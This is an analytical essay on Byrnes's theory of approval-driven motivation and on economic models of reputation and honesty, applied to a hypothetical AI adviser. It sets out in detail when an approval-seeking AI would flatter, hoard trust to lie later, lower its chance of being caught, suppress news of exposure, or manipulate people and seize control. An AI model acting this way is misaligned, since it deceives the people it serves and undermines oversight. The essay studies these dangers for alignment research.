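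Byrnes thinks this is the wrong way to explain the student. It requires an absurdly high discount factor, and the student has never become a doctor before, so no past experience of the reward could have taught their brain to value chemistry classes. Byrnes claims that the student's motivation today almost always comes from Approval Reward, because taking the class feels admirable now. Similarly, someone saving for three months to buy a car gives up small pleasures, but also feels proud of the plan and tells friends about it or imagines telling them. Byrnes concludes that saving is not really an unpleasant thing done for a later benefit, because it feels good straight away.

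Suppose the chemistry class causes the student 3 units of discomfort and the pride is worth 5. The student gains 2 units today and will enrol even with a discount factor of zero. The plan covers 15 years, but the reward that drives it arrives immediately. An agent can therefore have a long planning horizon without giving any weight to future reward, as long as thinking about the future is rewarding now.

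The same arithmetic applies to the founder's adviser. In month 1, the founder's irritation at hearing about the cancellations is an immediate punishment of, say, 3 units, while imagining a grateful founder in year three is an immediate reward. The adviser gives the warning if that thought is worth 5 units, but praises the plan if year three is too vague for the thought to be worth more than 1. The drive and the discount factor are the same in both cases, but the adviser responds more strongly to the imagined future in the first. One approval drive can therefore produce either turn-level sycophancy or long-horizon reputation management.

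Patience of this kind depends on what the audience admires. Byrnes gives the example of "earning to give", or taking a better-paid job in order to donate the money. He says people who first hear of it tend to assume it is a lie, because the first step, taking a lucrative job, doesn't look like charity. It has become more common now that a community admires it. An approval-driven agent would similarly struggle to begin a good plan whose early steps look bad to everyone it cares about.

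This argument rests entirely on everyday examples, which have other possible explanations. Someone saving for a car, for instance, may enjoy picturing the car. The examples make it plausible that immediate pride keeps many people working on long plans, but they don't support "almost always". Byrnes expects powerful AIs to lack Approval Reward and to act directly on preferences about the future instead, unless someone designs them differently.

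### Planning for prestige

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward produces two kinds of desire. One is the desire to impress a real person in the future, and the other is pride in what one is doing now. Only the first gives the agent a future outcome to plan for, and therefore a reason to remove obstacles to that outcome and resist changes to its goals.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses a theory popular among Byrnes's colleagues, that people generally act to maximise their future prestige and deceive themselves about it because the self-deception helps. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe, but that the motive is real and sometimes very important. He expects the motive to have terrible results in an AI far more capable than people. If such an AI wanted admiration, it would brainwash people into adoring it, then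 alter their brains so that they could feel more admiration than any human can now.

Byrnes also distinguishes between immediate and eventual approval, and expects an AI that wants the first to be sycophantic and one that wants the second to brainwash people. Suppose developers ask a powerful AI for a plan to keep future AIs safe. If its only goal is that they be pleased with the answer soon, it will at best give them a convincing plan, which may not be correct. Byrnes points out that specialists in the subject constantly disagree, so some of them must already have been convinced by plans that would fail. If the AI's goal is that people ultimately be pleased, Byrnes thinks the outcome is even worse, because the surest way to achieve this is to take control and change what pleases them.

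The second prediction assumes an AI with enormous power and no other motives. If an adviser cannot alter the founder's mind, and the founder can check its claims against the accounts, it has to earn approval in year three at least partly by giving good advice. A desire for eventual approval can therefore favour honesty while deception is risky or difficult. Byrnes worries about what happens when manipulation becomes easier than being useful.

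### Alex and his honest idol

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a man called Alex who takes pride in his honesty. Byrnes assumes this pride began with at least one person, Hugh, who values honesty and whom Alex greatly admires. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. Suppose Alex is sure the trick would work.

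Alex has to think about the trick before he can carry it out, and when he does, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad immediately, which pushes Alex to reject it, even though the real Hugh would be impressed later. Someone planning for prestige would consider only Hugh's reaction after the trick had worked, but Alex responds to what Hugh would think if he knew everything about the plan.

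Byrnes allows that Alex might still deceive Hugh, since other motives may outweigh this one. Hugh's real character doesn't matter, because only Alex's beliefs about him affect Alex's choices. The admired person could even be a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, and Byrnes takes this as a sign that pride of this kind is not a plan to obtain approval.

Most AI reward depends only on outward behaviour and its effects, and Byrnes calls this kind of reward "behaviorist". Approval Reward also responds to thoughts, including the thought of cheating. To illustrate behaviourist reward, Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot is seen following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would break them when it could do so unseen. A preference model that scores only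 finished replies is also behaviourist. It gives the same score to two identical warnings about the founder's cancellations, whether the adviser wanted to help or to impress.

Alex's pride resembles an older proposal for AI. In the 2010s, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed "approval-directed agents", which would take only actions their human supervisors would approve of. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's suggested training methods would work but thinks the basic idea may be worth keeping. He uses a 2018 explanation by the AI researcher Abram Demski, which compares two ways for an AI to cheat.

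An AI that maximises the output of a scoring function in its own code could edit the function to give a higher number. Designers can prevent this by having the AI use the current function to judge every plan, including any plan to edit the function. An AI that maximises a person's evaluation could likewise deceive or brainwash the person. Designers can similarly have it judge each plan by what the person would think of it now, before any manipulation. In Alex's mind, the imagined Hugh makes this judgement.

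Demski saw two difficulties with the solution. First, no human supervisor could review all the plans, because even one person on an ordinary day considers several every second. A workforce of AIs would need billions or trillions of evaluations, so each AI would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, which might not match the real one. Second, the substitute would know only what the supervisor knows, and might be unable to judge a plan that involved unfamiliar physics. Byrnes uses Alex's case to argue that a generally intelligent mind can work this way at all, but the case solves neither problem.

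Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) make a similar distinction without relying on Byrnes's theory. Following the philosopher Adam Smith, they separate the desire for others' regard from the feeling that one ought to behave in a certain way. They point out that someone motivated only by reputation would want only to appear to follow norms. The feeling of obligation, which they call "a sense of should", leads people to meet others' expectations without seeking any social or material reward.

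A felt obligation to meet expectations overlaps with self-image motivation, but it might not lead a person to disappoint everyone in the room, as pride in honesty can. If a founder expects encouragement, an adviser with a strong sense of obligation may feel they should give it. Byrnes's *Notes* describes a similar risk with pride in being helpful. Most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing a disagreement after the other person wants to drop it, so an AI that took pride in helpfulness as most people understand it could still be sycophantic. Self-image motivation protects against flattery only if the self-image includes telling people what they don't want to hear.

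### Does pride depend on the chance of being caught?

Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about honesty, yet when he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. In an imaginary debate with an optimist in the *Notes*, a pessimist argues that this thought deters Byrnes because he could be caught, even if that is unlikely. A much more capable AI could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would deter it from lying. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only while they have roughly equal power and can shame each other.

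The optimist replies that Byrnes cares about being honest and correct, and that his fear of being caught is not really about consequences. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. Disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right, even if he knows the person will think less of him. The optimist concludes that Byrnes dislikes being dishonest or wrong in private as well as in public.

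The second observation is weak evidence for pride. A person who wanted a lasting reputation for good judgement would also put up with some annoyance now, as the founder's reputation-managing adviser does in month 1. The first observation is somewhat stronger evidence, because a person gains little by impressing someone who doesn't mind the lie, although others could still hear about it. Both observations come from one man's introspection, and the theory of prestige-seeking predicts that people will misjudge their own motives.

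The pessimist also argues that even if pride can guide someone for a while, it may need occasional contact with people who could catch them. People sometimes go badly wrong when they are isolated or hold unchecked power. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Byrnes acknowledges that Lee did not have absolute power, and a single case cannot show how often power corrupts.

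Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic" and requires a particular setup. He also warns against mistaking caution for goodness, because an AI that is merely afraid of being caught will wait until it has a really good plan.

### Imagined approval without correction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in a discussion below Byrnes's essay about Alex and Hugh. If the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. A real Hugh can object when Alex misunderstands him, but an imagined Hugh approves of whatever Alex believes he would. Dai also could not think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. He thought people in these fields mostly want approval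 from other living people.

Byrnes answered that he was not proposing a plan for building safe AI. He cares less about what most people mainly do than about what a brain can do, because even a few examples give him something to study. He believes some people take pride in a virtue and sometimes act on it when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. In his view, this motive grows out of a lifetime of receiving approval but is "definitely NOT the same" as planning to get more.

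If such people exist, they show that pride can outlast the expectation of approval, but not that people keep taking pride in the right things, which was Dai's point. One reader of Byrnes's *6 reasons* reported deliberately replacing the abstract person whose approval they imagined with a fictional type of their own choosing. The reader said they began to take pride in selfish actions and were hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes the kind of drift that worried Dai. Byrnes told another reader that he had strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an AGI at all.

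Outside correction has its own dangers, and Byrnes describes the choice in the *Notes* as a dilemma. If an AI keeps learning from people's labels of which actions are good, it will eventually face situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant, and it will learn to satisfy the labels. If it stops learning from them, its early lessons will gradually lose their original meaning as its understanding of the world changes. The founder's adviser could learn what the founder likes to hear if correction continues, or rely on a notion of honesty that no longer fits the situation if it stops. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable but leans towards continued learning, since people also live with that one.

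An agent can have both pride and a desire for some future outcome. Byrnes's pessimist fears that the desire will eventually override pride by gradually changing the standards that pride depends on. An adviser that is proud of never lying but also wants the founder's admiration might come to see silence about its month-4 error as honest. The optimist replies that pride can also concern the future, so an agent that cares about its character could notice this pattern and object to it. Byrnes no longer thinks the problem is insoluble in principle, but he does not know how strong each motive would have to be.

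### Why seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty

Byrnes describes two ways a person might come to take pride in something, using an imaginary wine lover called Bob. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire wine experts, so he learns about wine and becomes proud of his knowledge. In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving the taste of wine. He therefore finds other enthusiasts exciting and comes to admire them, and Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the kind of person they would admire.

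The person-first route would let AI designers choose whose approval the system wants, but it would give them little control over what the system learned from that person's reactions. Byrnes points out that Hugh expresses approval every time he approves of an AI, though honesty may not be involved every time. How the AI comes across also affects Hugh's immediate reaction, so a system that learns by prediction will learn this connection early. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to appear honest before it learns honesty, and to end up with an ordinary desire for status.

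Suppose an AI makes 100 statements to Hugh. Ninety are honest and sound honest, five are honest but sound evasive, and five are lies that sound honest. Hugh can judge only how they sound, so he approves of all of them, including the lies, except the five that sound evasive. The rule "sound honest" predicts his reaction correctly all 100 times, while the rule "be honest" is wrong ten times. If both rules are equally easy to learn, the feedback favours "sound honest".

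Designers could stop this kind of learning while the AI was still earning approval honestly, and hope that its good motives would last. Byrnes doubts this would work because he does not think the good motives would come first. He prefers the desire-first route. He suggests giving an AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things, then relying on its social drives to turn these into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and believes his own honesty developed this way. Such an adviser would bring up the cancellations every month because leaving the mistake uncorrected would bother it too much.

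The second route also has problems. A love of understanding does not by itself make an agent honest with others, since a skilled liar also benefits from knowing the truth. Getting from private curiosity to public honesty depends on a process that Byrnes calls "cross-talk" between thoughts, and he is still unsure how it works. He admits that the plan is convoluted and that he may like it partly because it resembles his own temperament. He would keep some real human approval in the mixture despite the risk of sycophancy, because wanting approval from real people can also encourage an agent to respect what they want.

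### Approval-like behaviour in language models

Nobody has built Approval Reward into a language model, but Byrnes thinks today's models show some of the behaviour it produces in people, because they learn mainly by imitating human writing, much of it shaped by pride, shame and the wish to be liked. A model can therefore apologise, defer and stand by its principles without a circuit that rewards it for doing so.

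Optimists take this behaviour as a hopeful sign, while pessimists call it fake, brittle or unstable. Byrnes does not say whether it will last as models become more capable, because he does not expect language models to lead to AGI. He says AGI based on reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, which they currently don't know how to do.

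By imitating human writing, a model could acquire any of the motives in this section, or only the behaviour that goes with them. Human writing includes flatterers, people who carefully manage their reputations, and people who stayed honest even when it harmed them badly. We cannot predict from imitation alone which of these people a model will resemble when a founder asks about a business plan. Later training on ratings cannot reward Alex's reasons for being honest if the raters see only the reply.

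## When a patient approval-seeker is honest

An adviser that doesn't value honesty for its own sake may still tell the founder the truth, because flattery is risky. The founder might check the accounts, get a second opinion or run out of money, and then remember who praised the plan. Whether this risk keeps the adviser honest depends on how likely the founder is to find out, how much the adviser cares about later approval, and how much approval it would lose now by being honest.

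### The arithmetic of flattery

Suppose the adviser meets the founder once a month. Flattery earns 1 unit of approval each month until the founder discovers it, and nothing after that. Honesty earns a smaller amount, h, every month indefinitely. The exposure probability, p, is the chance each month that the founder discovers the flattery. The adviser's monthly discount factor is d.

For an honest adviser, this month counts for h, next month for h × d, the month after for h × d², and so on, which adds up to h / (1 − d). A flatterer collects 1 unit now but reaches next month undiscovered only with probability 1 − p. Each month therefore counts for d(1 − p) times the month before, and the total is 1 / (1 − d(1 − p)). Honesty wins when its total is larger, and solving for d gives:

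d > (1 − h) / (1 − h(1 − p))

The thresholds below assume that h is 0.7, meaning an honest adviser gets 30% less approval this month than it could have had.

| Chance of exposure each month | Honesty wins if d is above | At that d, approval loses half its weight in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 1 month |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3 months |
| 1% | 0.977 | 2½ years |
| 0.1% | 0.9977 | 25 years |
| 0 | no value | – |

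If flattery can never be exposed, it is the better strategy however patient the adviser is, because it earns 1 unit a month forever and honesty earns 0.7. Patience favours honesty in this model only because a flatterer could be exposed and lose approval later.

An adviser with a discount factor of 0.9 values permanent honesty at 7 units. It values flattery at 5.3 units if the monthly risk of being caught is 10%, but at 9.2 if the risk is 1%. This adviser stays honest only if the risk is above about 4.8%. At a discount factor of 0.99, a risk of just over 0.4% is enough, so a more patient adviser needs much less checking. The same threshold applies to a single month of flattery, so the adviser can't do better by flattering for one month and then reforming.

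### Saving up trust and spending it

Now suppose that, in a rare case, an investor asks the adviser whether the company is sound. A false "yes" would delight the founder, but the investor's accountants are certain to expose it within the month. If the adviser's discount factor is 0.9, it loses the 7 units that continued honesty is worth by lying, so it will lie if the founder's delight is worth more than that.

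Patience raises the gain needed to make an adviser lie, to 70 units at a discount factor of 0.99, but a large enough gain will always do it. A lower risk of exposure reduces the gain needed. If the lie has only a 50% chance of coming out, and the adviser can otherwise go back to being honest, the gain needed falls from 7 units to 3.85. Patience can also make an adviser save its reputation for a better opportunity. An adviser that expects a chance to gain 50 units by lying next month will turn down a chance to gain 10 today, and the founder will see only that it told the truth under temptation.

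Economists have studied this pattern since Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which models the choice of whether to rely on someone who may be a friend or an enemy. Only conduct can establish that person's credibility, so they benefit from building a record of accurate and useful information. Sobel also describes when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) describe an enemy's incentive to behave like a friend in order to have more opportunities later, in a partnership that lasts until someone exploits it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same sequence with advisers, where exploitation usually follows early trust-building and then destroys the trust.

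Sobel's enemy values trust only as a chance to mislead someone later, whereas the founder's adviser, an approval-seeker, enjoys the founder's good opinion every month. That makes the adviser slower to exploit that trust, but it doesn't remove the temptation to lie, because a big enough lie can earn more admiration than years of sound advice.

*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender whose interests only partly conflict with the audience's. In one example, a health agency wants the public to take precautions regardless of the risk of infection, while the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. The public doesn't know whether the agency is strategic or follows a fixed rule of mostly accurate warnings.

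In the agency's best equilibrium, it generally becomes less likely to tell the truth as its reputation improves. When its reputation is very high, it issues the warning even if the risk is low, and the public still complies. A false warning lowers the agency's reputation without destroying it, because an agency following the fixed rule also sometimes gives false warnings. The founder's adviser, by contrast, loses everything when the founder catches it lying, so a good record never makes it safe to tell a few lies. If real audiences forgive occasional lapses, a long record of honesty could make an adviser less reliable.

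### When the relationship has an end date

The adviser's calculation also changes if its contract has a fixed end date. Suppose the contract lasts 36 months, with h at 0.7, the discount factor at 0.9 and the monthly risk at 10%. The adviser flatters in month 36, when it has no later approval to protect, and in month 35, when it has only one month's approval to lose. Working backwards from there, we find that it is honest through month 31 and flatters in the last five months.

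This assumes that the founder doesn't expect the flattery in the last five months. A founder who did would ignore anything the adviser said in that period. The adviser would then have no reason to stay honest in month 31 and would start flattering earlier, which the founder would also expect. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first meeting, so the adviser could never build a reputation.

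The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a game about a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than giving in, but it might scare off the others. In the last market there are no others to scare off, so the store gives in. The next-to-last competitor can work this out, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Selten called this a paradox because real businesses seem to deter rivals by being tough.

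Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a very small doubt about the store's motives is enough to restore its reputation. In their model, competitors think there is some chance that the store enjoys fighting, which gives an ordinary store a reason to imitate one that does. Even if competitors put the chance at one in a thousand, they stay out as long as more than ten markets remain.

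To see where the ten comes from, suppose a competitor gains half a unit if the store gives in and loses half a unit if it fights. Entering is worthwhile only if the store is at least 50% likely to give in. If the store fights anyway, the next competitor must at least double its estimate that the store enjoys fighting. Nine doublings take an estimate of one in a thousand past one half, and a tenth would take it above certainty. So at most ten competitors can find it worth entering, and the ordinary store is willing to fight in every earlier market to keep them away. It starts to give in some of the time only near the end, and in the last market it always gives in.

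Kreps and Wilson also find a threshold for patience. If a fight costs the store 1 unit and each competitor that stays away is worth *a* units, a store with a discount factor below 1/(*a* + 1) gives in at the first challenge. The threshold is the immediate temptation divided by the sum of that temptation and the store's potential loss in each later period. The adviser's threshold has the same form when exposure is certain, and equals 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 0.3.

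Salonen and Wiberg apply the reasoning to trust. In each of five periods, a board must choose between a dull candidate worth 0.5 to it and an efficient one who is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks the efficient candidate has a one-in-three chance of sharing its preferences. If it chose only once, it would pick the dull candidate.

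When there are five periods, the board hires the efficient candidate at the start. If he secretly prefers the opposite policy, he follows the board's policy for three periods, has a 50% chance of following it in the fourth, and drops it in the fifth. The board can expect about 4.2 units in total, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate. It therefore gains from an employee who is only pretending, as long as it gives him nothing in the last two periods that he could use to do serious damage. The schemers in Cotra's hiring story pose the same danger.

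Whether a patient approval-seeker is honest depends on what its audience suspects. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a game by choosing the right small uncertainty. In their game, the store has a reason to act tough because its competitors wonder whether it likes to fight. An adviser has a reason to be honest if the founder wonders whether it is unusually honest, but a reason to hold back criticism if the founder wonders whether critics secretly work for a competitor. Stephen Morris's model, in which even an honest adviser lies, starts from this second kind of suspicion.

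### Deception in the laboratory

These theories assume that people reason many steps ahead and expect others to do the same. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) tested this assumption with a game modelled on Sobel's. In each of 20 periods, a sender learned whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. A receiver then chose any value from 0 to 1, earning more the closer it was to the hidden number, and afterwards learned whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

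One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more when the receiver was further from the truth. Receivers knew these proportions and that human senders lied about half the time overall, but in the main version they did not know what the senders were paid for. The 417 participants, mostly students in Paris, played several rounds with changing partners.

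The obvious way to cheat is to tell the truth in the first four periods and lie in the fifth. If nearly every human sender did this, alert receivers would expect the lie, and the senders would gain nothing from the four true messages that helped the receivers. In the standard theory, senders therefore mix their tactics so that each does equally well, and about 14% of them tell their first lie in period five.

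28% of senders told the truth in the first four periods and lied in the fifth. They averaged 361 points over those five periods, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier. A receiver was slightly more likely to meet one of these senders than the honest computer, so after four true messages the next one was about as likely to be false as true. Yet receivers on average trusted the fifth message about as much as the fourth.

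Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by the simple mistake of assuming that people, who lie half the time, do so at random. If that were true, a person would send four true messages in a row only one time in 16, while the computer always would. A receiver who initially sees a one-in-five chance that the sender is the computer would be 80% sure of it after four true messages, and would put the chance of a lie in period five at only 10%. Of the receivers who had seen no lie by then, 57% behaved this way, trusting the sender at least as much in each new period, including the fifth. Another 24% trusted the sender steadily up to period four and then became cautious. They earned more, averaging 695 points compared with 615 for the first group.

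The theory was more accurate about what happens after a lie. Once receivers had caught one, they almost stopped using the messages, as predicted. But people did not respond to changed incentives as the theory predicted. When the fifth period counted ten times as much, more senders should have saved their lie for it, but the share who did fell to 19%. When only one sender in ten was a computer, the share should have fallen to about 7.5%, but it stayed at 25%.

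Experience helped the receivers. In the last two rounds of the main version, 30% of those who had faced this trick before became cautious in period five, compared with 3% of those who had not. In another version, where everyone knew what the senders were paid for, saving the lie paid well in the first two rounds but gave no clear advantage in the last three.

The experiment is better evidence of when people lie than of whether they do, because each human sender in the 20-period games had to send between 9 and 11 false messages. Without that requirement, in a version that ended after period five, only 5% of senders told the truth four times and then lied, compared with about 3% if they had chosen at random. Ettinger and Jehiel say that neither the standard theory nor their own explains this result. The senders' interests were also opposed to the receivers', so the experiment is a better guide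 to Sobel's enemy than to someone who wants to be liked.

### Poor judges, late discovery and concealment

The receivers believed the lie in period five, but in other periods they put too little trust in senders with a clean record. Even after 15 or more true messages, when the sender was almost certainly the computer, they did not fully follow its advice. The founder might similarly mistake an honest adviser for a dishonest one, perhaps because a sound warning has not yet come true.

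Suppose that each month the founder has a 5% chance of wrongly giving up on an honest adviser and a 10% chance of catching a flatterer. At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is now worth 4.8 units instead of 7, which is less than the 5.3 units from flattery. If the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest adviser is 7% or more, no amount of patience makes honesty the better choice. In general, patience can favour honesty only if that chance is below h times the chance of catching a flatterer, so the honesty of a patient approval-seeker is limited by how well its audience can tell honest advice from flattery.

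The cancellations may take a year to hurt the company visibly, and until then the founder has little chance of recognising the flattery. At a discount factor of 0.9, twelve months of undetected flattery are worth 7.2 units, which is more than a lifetime of honesty, even if exposure is certain in month 13.

The assumption that exposure ends all approval is also harsh. Many people keep using an adviser who has let them down once, particularly one who is pleasant and cheap. Kreps and Wilson concede that they made reputation easy to destroy in their game, and remark that reputation's power "seems to be positively related to its fragility". In the example with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, flattery becomes the better choice if an exposed flatterer can still earn more than about 0.37 units a month.

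Whether an approval-seeking AI system is honest depends heavily on how many copies it counts as itself. Suppose 1,000 copies each advise a founder, each flatterer has a 0.1% chance of exposure a month, and a single exposure ruins the reputation of every copy. A copy that cares only about its own founder's approval needs a discount factor above 0.9977 to be honest. A system that cares about the approval all the copies receive must consider the chance that at least one founder finds out, which is 63% a month if the cases are independent. It needs a discount factor above only 0.40. Such a system would have a strong reason to be honest, and an equally strong reason to stop news of an exposure from spreading.

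The most important omission is that the adviser can influence the risk of exposure. It could make forecasts too vague to be proved wrong, discourage the founder from hiring an accountant, or mention only the encouraging figures. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) separates lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. An adviser can therefore deceive the founder without making a false statement that the founder could later discover. It may be easier to check whether someone keeps their word. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) analyses a patient player who announces an intended action before acting, so others can compare the announcement with the action.

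Patience also makes concealment more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 7 units, while flattery is worth 5.3 if the monthly risk of discovery is 10%. Reducing that risk to 1% would raise the value of flattery to 9.2, so the adviser would give up as much as 2.2 units of approval now to do it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% risk is enough to keep the adviser honest, but it would give up as much as 21 units to reduce the risk to 0.1%. A more patient adviser therefore needs a lower risk of discovery before it will lie to the founder, but it has reason to do far more to lower that risk.

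## When concern for reputation leads to dishonesty

In the threshold model, the adviser is tempted to lie to gain approval now, and the prospect of losing approval later deters it. But concern for its future reputation can also lead an adviser to lie, because the truth sometimes makes an honest adviser look dishonest. In those cases, the more the adviser values its reputation, the more it will want to lie.

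### An honest adviser and a suspicious listener

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but isn't soft on communism. If the analyst recommends better relations, officials may suspect communist sympathies and discount the analyst's advice on everything else. The analyst may therefore recommend the worse policy to remain useful to them.

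The founder's adviser could face the same problem. Suppose the founder asks whether to spend heavily on advertising, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Half of all advisers are biased and always say "yes", perhaps because an advertising agency pays them a commission. The other half report the truth. If 100 advisers each answer a different question like this, all 50 biased advisers say "yes", along with about 25 of the honest ones. Only 25 of the 75 who say "yes" are unbiased, so hearing "yes" lowers the chance that an adviser is unbiased from 1/2 to 1/3, while hearing "no" raises it to 1. An honest adviser who thinks the advertising would pay for itself can therefore convince the founder that it is unbiased by advising against it.

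These figures apply before the founder knows whether the advice was right. In Morris's model, the decision-maker learns the truth before the next decision, but the adviser's information is partly reliable, so an honest adviser can be wrong. If that information is right 75% of the time, and biased advisers still always say "yes", a "yes" that proves wrong lowers the chance that the adviser is unbiased to 20%. A "yes" that proves right also lowers it, to 43%, because honest advisers sometimes say "no" to a good opportunity and biased ones never do.

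Whether the lie is worthwhile depends on how much the next decision matters. Morris measures the harm from a bad decision by its squared distance from the best one, where 0 means no advertising and 1 means the maximum. With the same figures, the founder spends 0.58 after a "yes" and 0.25 after a "no". An honest adviser who believes the answer is "yes" but says "no" adds about 0.22 to the expected harm now, while the better reputation removes only about 0.019 next time. The lie is therefore worthwhile only if the next decision matters at least 12 times as much, as it might if this month's question is about a small campaign and next month's is about the founder's family savings.

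The problem gets worse once honest advisers start to lie. In the example of 100 advisers with perfect information, if honest ones who should say "yes" say "no" half the time, the chance that someone who says "yes" is unbiased drops from 1/3 to 1/5, and a third of the "no" answers are false. A truthful "yes" therefore damages an honest adviser's reputation more than before. Biased advisers then have a reason to say "no" too, because a "yes" damages their reputation more and persuades the founder less. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the advice on the current one ends up carrying no information, so the founder learns nothing about advertising or about who is biased.

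This complete breakdown occurs only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage. In the model, concern for reputation can also help by making biased advisers more moderate and easier for the listener to identify. The founder may be better off overall with advisers who care about their reputations, as long as they don't care too much.

### What makes the truth safe again

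Morris's result holds only if the listener suspects a bias in one known direction. If the bad adviser wants the opposite of whatever the listener wants, as in Sobel's model of friends and enemies, an honest adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. The same is true if the listener thinks biases towards "yes" and "no" are equally likely. But when there are more than two possible answers, advisers who could be suspected of bias in either direction tend to give answers closer to the middle, so the listener still loses information.

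For reputation to encourage lying, the advice must also be a matter of judgement. An adviser that can later prove what it knew has no reason to lie for its reputation, because the listener can treat anyone who misreported as biased. Paying advisers for accuracy could also help, though Morris notes that policy experts, journal referees and financial advisers often have no such contract. Finally, he considers a good adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake. This self-image motivation gives the adviser a reason to be honest even when nobody will believe the advice, which helps the listener tell good advisers from bad ones.

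A longer relationship has mixed effects. Suppose the founder is almost sure that the adviser is biased, and biased advisers always say "yes". An unbiased adviser could prove itself today with a false "no", but its first truthful "no" would do the same, and it will soon have reason to give one. On average, lying gains it only one extra "yes" that the founder believes. If harm is the squared distance from the best decision, the adviser loses three times as much as it gains by lying, even if it is extremely patient. But Morris shows that under other plausible measures of harm, it gains more than it loses, so patience does not guarantee honesty.

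### The mechanic who avoids necessary repairs

In Morris's model, the listener always hears the next piece of advice, even if they ignore it. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic to show that when customers can leave, an expert's wish to look good can destroy the whole value of the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains the reasoning and works out how far it extends.

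Suppose each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic has the same interests as the motorist. Each gains 1 unit from the right repair and loses 3 from the wrong one. Each motorist comes once and knows which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them. Motorists think there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is bad and replaces every engine.

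An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement in an unbroken run doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Starting at 10%, that chance rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. Motorists gain 1 unit on average from an honest mechanic and lose 1 from a bad one, so they stop coming once the chance passes 50%, which happens after the fourth replacement in a row.

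When the fourth car needs a new engine, the good mechanic gains 1 unit by replacing it but never gets another customer. A useless tune-up loses the mechanic 3 units but proves that he doesn't replace every engine. If that proof earns him 1 unit from every later customer, the tune-up is the better choice for any discount factor above 0.8. A less patient mechanic would replace the engine.

The fourth motorist can predict that a patient mechanic will now do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and so stays at home. This means the business already ends with the third engine, which gives the good mechanic the same reason to avoid that one. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so even the first customer never comes. Selten's chain-store paradox also reasons backwards, but a small doubt about the store's motives rescued its reputation, whereas a small doubt ruins the mechanic's.

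Ely and colleagues show that the result depends on customers being free to leave and on the mechanic being unable to show them anything new once they do. Every kind of service that attracts customers must also have some chance of looking like the work of a bad mechanic. Letting customers see how the cars run afterwards doesn't help much unless that evidence is perfectly accurate.

Several changes can keep the mechanic from losing customers. If customers think it likely enough that the mechanic would be honest whatever the consequences, they will keep coming even after several engine replacements in a row. The mechanic could also give each customer a gift large enough to make the visit worthwhile even with an unnecessary tune-up, since a bad mechanic would not do this. A smaller gift makes no difference. Ely and Välimäki add that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives,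 as a returning customer might.

Ely and colleagues also apply the idea to stockbrokers. If bad brokers always announce good times, an honest broker may be tempted to falsely announce bad times. But this temptation is weaker if fabricating a persuasive gloomy report takes more work than writing an honest one.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that consumers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on how often the firm failed other people's cars. A garage might therefore pass a car that should fail to avoid looking greedy for repair work, as the theory predicts. However, drivers may simply prefer garages that pass their cars, in which case the garage would be flattering its customers rather than proving its good faith.

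### Why evaluators get yes men

An employer often has no objective measure of whether advice was good, so a supervisor judges it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that this subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. The incentive arises because the firm has to motivate the worker to make an effort, even if the supervisor is not vain and does not enjoy agreement.

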